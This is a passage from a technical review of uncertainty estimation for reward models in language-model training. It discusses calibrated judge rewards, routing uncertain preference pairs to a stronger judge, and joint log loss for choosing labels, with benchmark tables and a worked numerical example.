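The derivation also assumes that one τ should control both how far the language model may move and how pessimistic the adversary may be. Hahami and colleagues say that these roles are distinct and that they tie them together for simplicity. The assumption fits poorly with the earlier experiments, because Coste and colleagues' KL weight of 0.01 would imply a variance weight of 50, while they used 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments and 0.5 in best-of-n sampling. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so their paper gives a good reason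 to care about the accuracy of the variance but no evidence that the derived penalty works better than a tuned one.

### Does a better-calibrated reward train a better model?

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, come closest to testing this directly. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, rewarding it with a judge's estimated probability that its final answer was correct. They compared two judges with the same 27-billion-parameter backbone. One judge's probability came from a head trained for making decisions, and the other's came from the language model's ordinary next-word probabilities.

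On the answers written during training, the judge with the special head had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the other judge. The Qwen model trained with the special-head judge solved 76.8% of the test problems, and the one trained with the other judge solved 75.5%. Qwen solved 72.2% before training and 76.9% when trained with the true answers as the reward. The 1.3-point difference between the judges has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each result comes from one training run. Better calibration may have helped, but this experiment can't confirm it.

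Even a clear difference would not have shown that calibration was the cause, because the better-calibrated judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often. The training algorithm also compares each answer's score with the average score of the eight answers to the same problem. In 57% of these groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so neither judge's scores could provide much useful training signal.

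Zhou and Biyik's control policies point the same way, since they performed similarly whichever uncertainty method supplied the rewards.

### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

Xu and colleagues used their Gaussian process head to decide which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that is more accurate but much slower. They compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random:

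| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, a harder test that varies the style of the answers. The judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%.

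The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time when pairs are chosen by uncertainty than when they are chosen at random. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as sending a random 42.5% (541 seconds). At equal time, the advantage of choosing by uncertainty shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.5.

The accuracy gain from routing equals the share of pairs sent to the judge multiplied by how much more accurate the judge is than the reward model on those pairs. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 26.7% of pairs raised accuracy by 8.6 points, so the judge was about 32 points more accurate on them. On random pairs, the difference was about 21 points. The reward model's error rate on its most uncertain pairs, which the accuracy–rejection curve already measures, therefore predicts much of the gain. The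 rest depends on the judge's accuracy on the same pairs.

Xu and colleagues did not compare their uncertainty estimate with the plain reward gap, which might identify many of the same errors without extra computation. They argue that using the gap would also send the judge pairs of responses too evenly matched for any judge to decide between, but they did not test this.

The combined system also served as the reward in reinforcement learning. When uncertainty-based routing sent about 18% of pairs to the judge, the resulting language model won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% for no routing. At a lower share of about 6.5%, random routing did slightly better on MT-Bench (7.71 to 7.65). These results have no error bars, so the gains in the trained models are less well established than the gains on the reward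 benchmarks.

### Why single-pair scores can miss what matters

Osband and colleagues prove that a model can have a low log loss on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than guessing, which is a theoretical reason to doubt the usual scores. Joint log loss scores the probability a model assigns to several labels together. If it is low, a decision-maker who maximises the expected payoff under the model is guaranteed to make nearly optimal decisions.

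Suppose a reward model has to predict two comparisons, each between a long answer and a short one, and has no idea which length annotators prefer. In one ensemble, every member gives the long answer a probability of 0.5 both times. In another, half the members give it 0.9 both times and the other half give it 0.1 both times. Both ensembles average 0.5 on each pair, so both have a log loss of 0.69 per pair whatever the labels are. Their joint predictions differ:

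| Labels for the two pairs | Members all say 0.5 | Members split between 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long, long | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Short, short | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One of each (two possible orders) | 0.25 for each order | 0.09 for each order |

The 0.41 is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. If annotators choose the long answer both times, the joint log loss is −log 0.25 = 1.39 for the first ensemble and −log 0.41 = 0.89 for the second. If they choose one long and one short answer, the first ensemble's loss is still 1.39, but the second's is 2.41. The second ensemble's expected loss is therefore lower than the first's when annotators prefer one length 90% of the time (1.16) and higher when they choose at random (1.65).

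This matters for choosing which pairs to label, because only the second ensemble can show that one label will help with other pairs. When the first label is "long", the second ensemble's prediction for the other pair rises from 0.50 to 0.82, while the first ensemble's stays at 0.50.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found this pattern in their reward models. The ensemble and the single model had similar log losses on single pairs, but the ensemble had a much better joint log loss and made the large label savings possible. The learning rate with the best joint log loss also worked best for active learning, though they tried only three. Infomax used the same kind of ensemble and still fell behind, so joint log loss does not fully predict results in use.

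Few comparisons of reward models report joint log loss, probably for practical reasons. Two randomly chosen test pairs are usually almost unrelated, so their joint prediction is close to the product of the separate ones. Osband and colleagues note that it may take a very large number of inputs to reveal a difference. They avoid this with dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs and then samples repeatedly from just those two. This requires several independent labels per input, but most preference datasets have one. A simulated annotator can supply as many as needed. Joint predictions also require samples of whole reward functions, such as the heads of an ensemble, because intervals for individual answers don't show which errors occur together.

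### Which scores have predicted which uses?

| Use | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing labels | Log loss on single pairs | Similar for two reward models with very different label savings |
| Choosing labels | Joint log loss | Better for the model that saved more labels, in one set of experiments |
| Training against the reward | ECE | Halving it gave no clear gain, in one experiment |
| Routing to a judge | Error rate among the most uncertain pairs | Enters the gain directly, tested with one estimator |
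| All three | Ranking score, confident true and false rates, EBCE | Not tested |

The last row covers most of the scores *RewardUQ* uses to rank its methods. A higher ranking score might still predict better results, but nobody has tested this by scoring several estimators this way and putting them all to the same use on a language model.

*ActiveUltraFeedback*'s code would allow such a test for labelling because it accepts other uncertainty estimators, and the ETH researchers list this as future work. Testing routing first would take less compute, because a researcher could store a strong judge's verdict on every test pair once, then calculate the accuracy of each method's routing without training another language model.
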